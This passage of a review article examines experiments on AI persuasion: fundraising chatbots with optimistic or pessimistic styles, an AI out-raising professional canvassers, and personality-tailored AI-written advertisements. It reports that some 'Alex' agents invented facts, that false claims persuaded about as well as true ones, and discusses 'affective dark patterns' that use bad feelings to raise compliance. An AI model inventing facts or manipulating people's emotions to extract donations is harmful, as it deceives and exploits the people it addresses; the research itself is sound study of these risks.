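The only hint of an effect is that people gave slightly more to pessimistic agents, the opposite of the prediction. Genç and colleagues call this difference marginal in their results, but write in their discussion that participants "donated significantly more". The p-value before rounding is about 0.053. The test was one of three, one for each pair of styles, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.017.

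Pessimistic agents didn't do consistently better on the second question either, in which people divided €10 between two charities. The agent with the largest share was pessimistic, submissive and emotional, but a pessimistic, authoritative and emotional agent was one of the two with the smallest share.

The comparison of emotional and rational agents can rule out only a large difference. Donations in the team's previous experiment had a standard deviation of about €3.60. If they varied as much here, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over €1 between the two halves of the sample. The team would probably have missed a 50-cent advantage for emotional appeals, though that would matter a great deal to a charity. Many people also failed to recognize rational reasoning when it came from a pessimistic agent, which would have made any difference smaller.

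### Clear effects on mood and trust

The styles had much clearer effects on how people felt. Those who talked to a pessimistic agent reported a mood almost two points worse on a nine-point scale and felt less in control. They also trusted the agent less (by 0.22 points on a five-point scale) and thought it less competent (by 0.37). People rated rational agents 0.36 points more competent than emotional ones. They rated submissive agents slightly more benevolent than authoritative ones, though that difference was marginal (p = 0.05).

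Unexpectedly, the agents that people judged the least and most risky to deal with, of all the agents, both argued from figures; the least risky were optimistic and the most risky were pessimistic. Telling an agent to "use statistics" can therefore lead it to reassure or alarm people, depending on what the statistics are about.

Genç and colleagues also report that pessimistic agents lowered people's emotional affinity for the cause, which they measured with a survey item asking how participants imagined the animals felt. A low score may mean only that people believed what Alex told them about dying wildlife, so it isn't evidence of indifference. Answers to a separate set of questions about sympathy for the animals and the charity did not differ significantly between the agents.

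### How a less trusted agent could raise more

People who trusted Alex more also gave more. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimistic agents scored lower on both and still received slightly more money. An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once:

| Agent | Share of recipients who trust it | Average gift from those who trust it | Average gift from the rest | Average overall |
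|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | €6 | €4 | €5.20 |
| Pessimistic | 50% | €7 | €5 | €6.00 |

With either agent, people who trust it give €2 more than people who don't. Fewer people trust the pessimistic agent, which lowers donations by an average of 20 cents per person, but something else about it raises everyone's donation by €1.

On the real figures, if trust and competence affected donations at the rates above, pessimism would have reduced the average gift by about €0.55 (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92). Pessimistic agents would raise more money only if some other effect of pessimism added more than that. The estimate is too high if trust did not cause the donations. Participants rated Alex after deciding how much to give, so some may have rated Alex highly to match a generous gift.

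Genç and colleagues suggest that the other influence may be explained by negative-state relief, a theory that people help others partly to escape a bad mood. They did not test this explanation, and they note that psychologists dispute the theory. Participants who reported a better mood gave more, which seems to count against the theory. But they reported their mood after the donation question, so giving might already have cheered them up, as the theory predicts. A grim account of dying animals could also make the need seem more urgent, whatever the listener's mood.

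The team proposes the term "affective dark patterns" for designs that use bad feelings to increase compliance. The experiment shows clearly that a prompt can make people feel worse, but it provides only weak evidence that feeling worse makes them donate more.

### Did the recipient's own empathy matter?

The team also asked participants 12 questions about their general tendency to empathize, such as whether they would call themselves soft-hearted, to learn how people's own personality affects their response to the agent's personality. But the paper reports no result on this, so it remains unknown whether empathetic people gave more or whether emotional agents did better with them. Sympathy after the chat was the strongest predictor of donations, at €1.89 per point, but it measures how people felt about this cause after they had made their choice, not their general tendency to empathize.

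People were randomly assigned to a version of Alex, so the experiment does not test tailoring. The data could still be used to look for an interaction between the agent's style and the recipient's empathy, but the sample is small for that purpose. With two styles and two levels of empathy, each group would have about 90 people. To have a good chance of being detected, the advantage of emotional agents would have to be about €2 greater among empathetic people than among the rest. A direct test of tailoring would also need a group that received a fitted message, like the readers of demographically tailored posts in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*.

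### An earlier experiment with the opposite tendency

Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, had already compared optimistic and pessimistic agents. Their 344 participants talked for three minutes with an agent for another invented wildlife charity, then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give. In a pilot, people had found five-minute chats too long and the agent's repeated requests pushy, so the team shortened the chats and had the agent explain more about how the charity used donations. Participants gave the optimistic agent €5.42 on average and the pessimistic one €4.82. This difference was also not significant (p = 0.08), and it was in the opposite direction from the later result.

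In the 2026 paper, Genç and colleagues describe that earlier finding in two incompatible ways. In their literature review, they correctly state that the agent's attitude affected trust but not donations. But when they explain their hypotheses, they write that people were more inclined to donate to the optimistic agent, and in their discussion they try to explain why the new result contradicts the old one.

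Neither experiment established a difference, so the opposing tendencies may be due to chance. They are about equally strong and almost cancel out when combined. However, a gap this large would be unusual by chance alone (a rough calculation gives p = 0.01), so the effect of pessimism may depend on something that changed between the experiments. One possibility is age, since 63% of the participants in 2025 were under 35, while the average age in 2026 was 45. The later agents also varied in authority and reasoning.

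In both experiments, people found the optimistic agent more trustworthy and competent, and felt better after talking to it. The agent's attitude did not consistently affect how much they said they would give.

Pictures had a clearer effect on donations than attitude did. Before the chat, two-thirds of the participants in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* saw either a heartwarming or a distressing AI-generated image of a polar bear with two cubs. They gave about €1 less than people who saw no image and reported less sympathy for the cause. The distressing image had the worst results. The team had expected the heartwarming one to increase donations. Fundraisers therefore can't assume that a picture will help an agent just because photographs of children have helped some charity letters.

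### An emotional script and a logical one

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024), students used a mock-up of an animal rescue charity's website and believed they were talking to its chatbot. A researcher in another room typed the replies from a fixed script. No AI was involved, although the experiment is sometimes described as a test of emotional and logical chatbots.

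A chatbot asked students who were entering a raffle for $10 how much of the prize they would donate. Half of the students met a chatbot with an avatar, the name Benji and a short life story, and the other half met one without these features. The logical script included the figures that 6.3 million pets enter American shelters each year and only 4.1 million find a home. The emotional script described a rescued cat that had lost an infected leg.

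Of the 76 students in the final sample, 62 offered the full $10 and four offered nothing. It is easy to be generous with a prize one will probably not win, especially when the fundraiser asks directly and waits for an answer. The name and life story had no significant effect on donations, but with so many people at the maximum, there was hardly any room for one version to do better than another.

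The analysis did not directly compare donations after the emotional script with donations after the logical one. Novozhilova and colleagues treated the script as something that might change how people reacted to the name and life story, and tested whether those reactions affected giving. They found no such effect. They recommend combining a logical appeal with an unnamed chatbot because people had the most favorable impressions of the chatbot in that combination, but this doesn't show that a logical appeal raises more money.

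### When the storyteller is an AI

The same words can have a different effect if people believe that an AI wrote them. Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues at Renmin University tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers*, using written appeals with no conversation. According to Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, a summary of the research, in the first of three experiments the researchers gave 345 people 100 tokens each and later converted the tokens into real money. Participants read about a seriously ill girl, in the first person ("I") or the third person ("she"), and learned that the fundraiser was either a human or an AI.

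| Fundraiser | First-person story | Third-person story |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

An AI fundraiser raised 25 more tokens with a first-person story than with a third-person one, while a human fundraiser raised about 25 fewer. Talhelm had expected an AI that said "I" to seem strange. In a second experiment, with 355 people and a story about an orphaned student, the pattern appeared to depend on how much sympathy people felt, not how credible they found the fundraiser. In a third, with 663 people, the pattern disappeared when the appeal concerned an anonymous group instead of one person.

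Talhelm tentatively suggests that people suspect that a human who tells a moving story wants something, and are less suspicious of a machine. Participants did rate human fundraisers as more manipulative than AI ones, even when the appeals were identical. If this explanation is right, an AI might succeed with an emotional appeal that would put people off if a human made it.

These effects are surprisingly large. A gap of 25 tokens is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the average effect of identifying a victim in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. Other teams should repeat the experiment before charities rely on it. The experiment doesn't show that AI fundraisers are better in general, because the best human version raised slightly more than the best AI version.

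Chicago Booth reports that AI messages designed to pass as human did worse than messages labeled as AI. But Genç and colleagues cite an experiment by Weiyan Shi's team in which agents raised more when people took them for humans. That experiment used conversations, and people may expect different things from a conversation than from a short text.

### Eight strategies for getting people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes much larger experiments in the UK, which recruited 14,779 adults and measured what people did after talking to an AI. The researchers instructed AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral.

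In the first of two experiments, participants could also donate part of a bonus to the organization behind the petition. Those who had talked with the AI about the petition gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 8 pence. The effect was modest, but the AI had been asking for a signature rather than money.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. One aroused emotion, another provided facts about the issue, and another explained what a person's action would achieve. All of them worked, and they differed much less than one might expect:

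| Strategy | Increase in petition signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the AI free to choose among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Getting small commitments before larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue (the least effective of the eight) | 16.2 |

Of the eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue was among the best at changing people's opinions but the worst at getting them to sign. Across the strategies, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore warn that research on attitudes, including comparisons of personalized and generic messages, may reveal little about behavior.

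The combined strategy comes closest to tailoring, since the AI could change its approach as it learned about the person. It beat the best single strategy by 2.5 points, but some or all of that gain could come from using several techniques in one conversation, regardless of the recipient. An experimenter could test this by having the AI use the sequence of techniques it had chosen for somebody else.

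The experiment also found that the conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. Like agreeableness in the recorded conversations, prior support helps fundraising organizations decide whom to approach.

### An AI against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers, a tougher standard than a neutral chat. The 18 canvassers were recruited from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most successful. Recipients talked by text with a canvasser or the AI, typically for ten minutes, without being told which. They then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

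| Conversation | Recipients | Extra donated out of £1, compared with a neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

The AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers'. The share of recipients who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who donated gave about 13p more.

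This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can raise real money, since the experiment was large, randomized and planned in advance. It is weaker evidence about fundraising as canvassers normally do it. The canvassers had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start a reply while the other person was writing. In the company's earlier fundraising for the charity, donors gave about £36.50 each on average, and people may give up 50p of a bonus much more readily. The recipients had also chosen to take part in a paid study, so they may have been more willing than passers-by to listen to a fundraiser.

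The AI's only strategy was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the terms used for Alex, this is closer to a rational appeal than an emotional one. But no other version of the AI asked for money in this experiment, so the result does not show that facts persuade better than stories. Recipients also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the survey, including emotional ones it had not been instructed to use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may rate every technique highly.

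### When the AI had to reply at human speed

The donation experiment was the last of four. The other three measured opinions on British policy questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI was more persuasive in every comparison there too. It changed opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen crowd workers did, by 5.6 more than the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and by 5.9 more than professional canvassers. It also outperformed debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

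Forty-three of the debaters tried again after eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the same experiment, the researchers limited one group of AIs to messages about as long as a debater's and made them wait about as long as a debater did before replying.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
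|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can provide. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the human and AI groups in the experiments, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The restriction changed both length and speed, so it can't show which mattered.

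The human persuaders' accounts also suggest that a personal approach could not replace information. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, though the persuaders chose their approach themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong.

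Nobody tested the human speed limit on donations, so it is not known whether Claude would still have beaten the canvassers if it had written more slowly and briefly. The result for opinions may not carry over to donations, because in the petition experiments, facts about an issue changed opinions but were not especially good at getting people to act. A donor may also need only one convincing fact, such as what £1 buys, which an AI can fit into 50 words.

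### An advantage without personality tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues describe no tailoring to personality in any of the four experiments. Claude could answer questions and respond to objections, but it used the same strategy with everyone. In the policy debates, the AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. Of the 14 characteristics tested, only the person's initial opinion and prior knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of that lead. These results compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not rule out that different people respond best to different appeals.

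About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the recipients a new £1 bonus and asked them to donate again. Neither the people who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave a detectably larger share than the control group. The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a typical gap of ten months. A charity can collect a single gift at the end of the chat, but it would probably have to keep talking to people to get regular donations.

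## Experiments that matched AI-written messages to personality

None of the fundraising agents received a profile of the recipient's personality. In the trials described here, researchers told a language model which trait to write for, or which character to adopt, and measured participants' traits with a questionnaire. Most of the messages advertised products or political causes. The trials almost always recorded what people said about a message rather than what they did after reading it.

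### Adjectives in a prompt

Matz and colleagues (2024) ran some of the first such trials in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. People had written the advertisements for the 2017 Facebook campaigns, which Sandra Matz also led, but GPT-3 wrote these, from prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The prompt for introverts used "reserved and quiet" instead. The team wrote similar prompts for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, but left out neuroticism because a message written for calm people would probably appeal to anxious people too.

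Participants saw the two versions for each trait side by side and marked on an 11-point scale which was more effective. The team then repeated the test with sneaker advertisements written by ChatGPT. The table shows how strongly each trait predicted a preference for the version written for high scorers. For example, 0.40 means that a participant who was one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations further toward the version for extraverts. Asterisks mark statistically significant results (p < 0.05).

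| Trait | iPhone, 120 people | iPhone, 471 people | Sneakers, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36* | 0.16* | 0.19* |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29* | 0.20* | 0.08 |
| Extraversion | 0.40* | 0.29* | 0.19* |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects were smaller in the larger sample, which is common when a first experiment has few participants. Some of the 471 people were told that an AI had written the advertisements, and others were also told that it had tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably changed the preference for advertisements that matched the person's own personality.

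As in most research on matching, the alternative was a mismatched message, so these preferences say little about the gain over a generic one.

### What people said they would pay

Matz and colleagues also asked people how much they would spend. In one experiment, 192 people read four iPhone advertisements one at a time. For each extra standard deviation of extraversion, people said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts, controlling for their answers to the other three advertisements. The corresponding increase for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

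The effect on price did not appear in a stricter, preregistered test. Each of 320 people saw only one iPhone advertisement, either the lively or the quiet one, so nobody could compare them. Matching still improved ratings (0.25 standard deviations) but had almost no effect on the price people said they would pay (0.04). The price estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.27), so a modest effect remains possible. Extraverts said they would pay more whichever advertisement they saw.

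The last experiment came closest to what a tailoring agent would do. The team invited back 297 people whose personality scores it already had and identified whether each person's most extreme trait was openness, conscientiousness or extraversion. ChatGPT then wrote advertisements tailored to that trait, and each person saw both these and generic ones. In a comparison of only the first advertisement each person saw for a product, personalized advertisements for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher than generic ones on a seven-point scale. People who saw the personalized versions also said they would spend $117 more on the trip, on a slider that went up to $2,000. For sneakers, neither difference was significant.

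The Rome result is the paper's best evidence that matching can beat a generic message, but the advertisements may have differed in more than how well they matched the reader's personality. The generic example in the paper has about 70 words, while the three personalized examples have about 95 to 120 and mention more things to do. Longer advertisements with more reasons to visit might have done better whatever the reader's personality. A fairer comparison would include an advertisement that ChatGPT had written for someone with a different personality.

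Across all the experiments, including some that matched messages to moral values or politics, 20 of 33 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. That is a much higher proportion than in the recorded donation conversations, where six of 50 interactions were significant. The evidence is weakest on whether liking a message leads people to pay for something.

### Political advertisements rewritten for openness

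In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested only openness. They gave a language model a short definition of openness and asked it to rephrase each of a set of real political advertisements from Facebook, once for people high in openness and once for people low in it. About 800 British adults rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements rephrased by GPT-3 on a five-point scale, and another 800 or so rated ten rephrased by ChatGPT. Each person saw one of the two versions of each advertisement.

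The team also used software to score how open a reader each text would appeal to. It then calculated the distance between reader and text:

mismatch = |reader's openness − text's openness|

Both scores are in standard deviations. Each unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 points with ChatGPT's texts (p < 0.001) and by 0.01 with GPT-3's (p = 0.057). When the same team tested existing advertisements, unaltered, each unit lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08.

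GPT-3 may have done worse because it hardly followed the instruction. Across all its rewritten advertisements, the high- and low-openness versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations on the software's score, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. The researchers then selected the ten pairs with the largest differences from each model, so a campaign that used every rewritten text would probably see a smaller effect.

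Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter in large electorates. They estimate by simulation that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people out of 100,000. But "persuaded" here means that someone's rating of an advertisement rises above the middle of the scale, and nobody in the experiments reported a changed vote.

In three later experiments by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), readers also gave higher ratings to human-written political advertisements that matched their openness (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

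### When the facts stay the same

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) offers an explanation for why matching works in some trials and fails in others. In three experiments with 618 people in China, GPT-4 wrote pairs of short messages, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. Participants compared the messages in each pair on how persuasive they were, how much they improved attitudes and how much they made people want to act.

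The first experiment, with 189 people, tested messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination tailored to openness or conscientiousness. Ten psychology graduate students could all tell which trait each message was aimed at, but matching worked only for the vaccination message aimed at conscientiousness. Conscientious people favored that message by about 0.7 standard deviations more than less conscientious people did.

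When the researchers reread the messages, they saw that GPT-4 had changed the arguments along with the style. In the smartwatch advertisement for down-to-earth people, it described health data, calls and payments. In the one for open, artistic people, it called the watch a "timepiece of art" and wrote little about what the watch did. An open-minded reader might enjoy that style and still see no reason to buy the watch.

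In the second experiment, with 219 people, Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to mention the same core features, such as health monitoring, calls and mobile payment, in both versions of a message, which they call semantic anchoring. The open version now described paying at a café with a flick of the wrist, while the traditional version described convenient everyday shopping. Matching effects of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations appeared in every comparison except smartwatches and conscientiousness, where the effect was 0.26 (p = 0.07). In the third experiment, with 210 people and five new topics, matching was significant in 16 of 18 comparisons. Those 18 are not fully independent, because they come from three questions about each of six pairs of messages.

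The researchers did not randomly assign people to anchored or free messages within one experiment, so other differences between the samples could have contributed. Chance could also have contributed, because with about 88 people in each half of the sample, the first experiment would have missed a true effect of 0.35 more than a third of the time in any one comparison. In the new smartwatch prompts, the researchers also told GPT-4 to keep the content substantive and avoid flashy language, which could have improved the open version whether or not the features were the same.

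If the explanation is right, an earlier trial that found no matching effect may show only that one version made a poor case. Matz and colleagues point out, for example, that none of their messages for agreeable people mentioned altruism or social harmony, which such people tend to value. Where a trial did find an effect, the arguments may have produced it, with style contributing little. Matz and colleagues' Rome advertisement for extraverts promised nightlife and new friends, while the one for careless people promised a trip without schedules, so the two differed in the holiday they offered as much as in style. The vaccine result also fits this reading, because the effect for conscientiousness fell from about 0.7 to no more than 0.45 once both versions had to make the same points.

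A charity should care whether its messages persuade through style or argument, though an advertiser may not, because the facts about what a donation buys are the same for every donor. The charity can honestly choose which facts to emphasize, but an agent that is free to change the content may invent facts, as the agents called Alex did.

### An appeal for disaster relief

One of the five topics in the third experiment was donating to disaster relief. Apart from the vaccine messages, this was the only prosocial appeal in this research. GPT-4 wrote one version for agreeable people and one for disagreeable people. Both had to describe support for recovery and practical help that brings hope to the affected communities.

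More agreeable participants favored the agreeable version more than less agreeable ones did. But participants as a whole also preferred it, by about half a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues call this a topic stereotype, a shared expectation about how people talk about a subject. People expect a request for disaster relief to sound warm and an advertisement for a music festival to sound lively.

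The significant matching effects in the experiment, measured as the gap between the two halves of the sample, ranged from 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations. If the gap for donations were at the top of that range, the less agreeable half would be roughly 0.34 below the overall average. That average was about 0.5 toward the warm version, so even the less agreeable half would prefer it on average. A charity that knew everyone's agreeableness would therefore still do best to send the warm appeal to both halves.

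Tailoring can help more when people have no shared expectation. Participants as a whole had no clear preference between versions of a bottled water advertisement, so the better version could differ from person to person. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend personality tailoring mainly for neutral topics like this one, and charity appeals are seldom neutral.

No money changed hands. Participants compared the two versions side by side, which probably made the difference in style more noticeable than it would be in a single letter. Nearly all were graduates, and the average age in the third experiment was 24. The researchers suggest that Chinese norms about collective welfare may strengthen the preference for warmth, so the result needs testing outside China.

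### Advertisements by AI and by people

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written advertisements with human-written ones. In the first experiment, 400 American crowd workers each rated a one-line advertisement for an imaginary phone, written by a human or GPT-3.5 for people high in either openness or neuroticism. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's advertisement for open people an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. Tailoring to neuroticism showed no benefit, and neurotic people gave slightly, but not significantly, lower ratings to the advertisements written for them.

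These comparisons are between different people who saw the same advertisement, and open people may simply like new phones, so the experiment is weak evidence that matching messages to openness makes them more persuasive.

Among people whose personality matched the advertisement, GPT-3.5's texts and the human ones got similar ratings. When participants chose their favorite of all four, the machine's texts together received 51% of the choices and the human texts 49%. This near tie hides a difference between the traits:

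| Advertisement written for | By a human | By GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31.8% | 26.2% |
| Neuroticism | 17.0% | 24.9% |

A second experiment, with 800 people, tested advertisements that each used one general principle, such as an expert's authority or the product's popularity, instead of matching the recipient's personality. People preferred the AI version 59% of the time. The preference was strongest for advertisements that used authority (63%) or popularity (62.5%), and it was not significant for those that stressed scarcity (51.5%).

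The two experiments cannot show that general principles suit AI better than personality tailoring does, though the paper's subtitle, *From Personalization Parity to Persuasion Superiority*, could suggest it. The second experiment also used newer models, including GPT-5, and gave each advertisement its own picture, while the first used the same picture throughout. About a third of participants' explanations mentioned the colors or how the AI's images and text went together.

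### Health messages with and without a profile

The trials so far mostly compared messages for one kind of person with messages for the opposite kind. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a model writes better messages when it has the recipient's Big Five scores. Ninety people described five moments from the past week, and GPT-4o wrote messages that might have encouraged them to exercise at those moments. The researchers used four methods to generate the messages, each with and without the scores.

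Using people's scores to write messages made no detectable difference to how personal, appropriate or engaging they found individual messages. The four methods also did about equally well, although two drew on earlier participants' feedback for each message and another required extra training of the model.

Hofer and colleagues did find that people who received a larger share of personality-informed messages rated the messages as a whole better on 14 of 17 questions. They suggest that an agent may build rapport over many messages even if tailoring doesn't improve any single one. But the shares ranged only from 40% to 57%, a difference of about four messages, since people received about 26 on average. It would be surprising if four more personality-informed messages improved someone's opinion of the whole set when those messages weren't rated any better individually.

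The shares were also not random, because the model decided whether a message was appropriate for each situation and withheld about a third of the messages. People's situations could have influenced both which messages they received and how they felt about them. Participants also rated everything after the fact, so they had no developing relationship with an agent. To test the rapport theory, a researcher could randomly assign people to receive either only personality-informed messages or none of that kind for several weeks, and record how much they exercise.

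### Agents that resemble the user

An agent can also match the personality it projects to the recipient's. The idea, which psychologists call similarity-attraction, is that people tend to like those who resemble them. Studies of older, scripted chatbots had mixed results on whether this applies to machines. Some found that people engaged more with a chatbot as extraverted as they were, while others found no benefit or a preference for an opposite personality.

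Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, found some support for giving an agent a personality similar to the user's. They had 150 people plan a trip with an agent that was low, medium or high on all Big Five traits. The closer the match, the more people liked and trusted the agent, and extraversion mattered more than most traits. People also preferred the medium agent overall. These may partly be the same result, because most people score near the middle of the scales, so the medium agent was the closest match for many of them.

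*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found no such benefit and also measured persuasion. A thousand British adults gave their opinion on a subject such as space exploration before and after discussing it for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which acted as either an extravert or an introvert. The two agents changed opinions by almost the same amount (0.198 and 0.200 points), and it made no difference whether the agent's personality resembled the participant's.

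Personality did affect how people felt about the introverted agent. Introverts trusted it less than extraverts did and found it less warm and competent, contrary to similarity-attraction. Introverts and extraverts liked the extraverted agent about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that two quiet partners struggle to keep a conversation going, or that people now expect chatbots to be outgoing. Either explanation gives a fundraiser a reason to use the extraverted agent with everyone.

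The clearest evidence that personality pairings can matter comes from a task that involved no persuasion. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, randomly paired 1,258 people with agents that were high or low on each Big Five trait, and had each pair design advertisements for a think tank. Independent raters judged the advertisements. Pairing an extraverted person with a conscientious agent lowered quality by 0.39 standard deviations, the largest effect. Extraverts wrote better text with an extraverted agent, but open people wrote better text with a conscientious one, so the better pairings were not always the similar ones.

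These results survived a correction for the number of tests, unlike the interactions in the recorded donation conversations. They concern work that two partners share, where an agent can help by questioning a bad idea. A donor is not working with the agent to make a good advertisement, so the pairings that worked here do not show which agent personality suits which donor when the agent asks for money.

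### Results by trait

The table combines the results for AI-written messages. "Fixed content" means that both versions had to mention the same core features.

| Trait | Did people prefer matched messages? | Would they pay more? | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Yes for phones, sneakers and political advertisements; for smartwatches and vaccines only with fixed content | $19 for a phone, not significant | Preference: yes, by separate teams |
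| Conscientiousness | Yes for phones and vaccines; no for sneakers | Not tested separately | Preference: partly, depending on the topic |
| Extraversion | Yes for phones, sneakers and a music festival | $33 for a phone in one experiment, no clear effect in the next | Preference: yes; payment: no |
| Agreeableness | Yes for disaster relief; no for phones and sneakers | Not tested | No |
| Neuroticism | No for phones | Not tested | Only one trial |

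Even the third column contains only stated amounts, and none of these trials recorded whether a matched message led its reader to buy or donate anything. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* used real money in its donation experiment, but it tailored its appeals to age, gender, politics and religiosity instead of personality.

Researchers disagree about how much ratings can substitute for measures of behavior. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find a message and their attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues describe the main objection, which is that such a correlation doesn't show that the message with the higher average rating will persuade more people. They also cite a counterexample, in which advertisements against vaping that people had rated as more persuasive later left them less inclined to vape.

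The conversations with GPT-5 support the objection. People found the agent more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their minds more when it disagreed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, partly because of the mixed results with charity agents.

The researchers in these trials also knew people's traits from questionnaires, which an agent outside the laboratory would usually lack. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review, classifies such studies by design choices that include the source of personal information. That source makes a large difference to the likely effect. In the iPhone experiment with 471 people, extraversion predicted preference for a matching advertisement with a coefficient of 0.29. If an agent had only GPT-4's estimates from Facebook posts, which correlate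 with questionnaire scores at about 0.31, the expected coefficient would be 0.29 × 0.31, or about 0.09.

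## Experiments that compared tailored messages with strong generic ones

Whether tailoring seems to work depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short arguments about support for NATO. Arguments written without any facts about the reader raised agreement by 8.4 percentage points. Arguments tailored with accurate facts raised it by 5.6 points, and those tailored with false facts raised it by only 1.0 point. Tailoring would therefore seem to make an argument nearly six times as persuasive if the version with false facts were the only comparison.

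Only the comparison with a generic message shows whether tailoring is worth the effort. Some experiments include neither a generic message nor a mismatched one on the same subject. For example, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* cites one in which people gave more after a personalized chatbot conversation than after a non-personalized one about an unrelated subject, a result that the difference in subject alone could explain.

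The generic message also has to be strong. Ideally, the same model writes both messages at the same length, from prompts that differ only in the information about the recipient.

### Donation posts tailored to age, gender, politics and religion

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, by Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), describes two experiments that include both comparisons and measure donations of real money. The participants were 658 Americans in the first experiment and 642 in the second. Each saw six short social media posts on one page, and each post asked for donations to a different cancer research charity. People wrote three of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three contained one generic post, one tailored to the participant and one tailored to somebody else. Participants could keep a bonus of $0.10 or divide it among the charities as they liked.

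The tailoring used the participant's age group, gender and political leaning, and whether they were religious. GPT-4.5 received a profile such as "young, female, religious, left-wing" and an instruction to suit the tone, language and message to that audience. To choose a mismatched post, the team reversed every trait in the profile. A religious conservative man over 55, for example, saw a post written for a young left-wing woman who was not religious.

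In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, they did:

| Post | Share of the bonus donated (AI and human posts together) | Persuasiveness of AI posts, out of 7 | Persuasiveness of human posts, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the participant | 13.7% | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| Tailored to somebody else | 11.0% | 4.55 | 4.44 |

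The tailored posts raised 23% more money than the generic ones (p = 0.01), but with a ten-cent bonus, the difference was only a quarter of a cent per post.

The apparent effect of tailoring GPT-4.5's posts also depended on the comparison. Raters found the tailored posts no more or less persuasive than the generic ones, but if the experiment had contained no generic posts, tailoring would have seemed to raise the persuasiveness ratings by 0.38 points.

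### What changed between the two experiments

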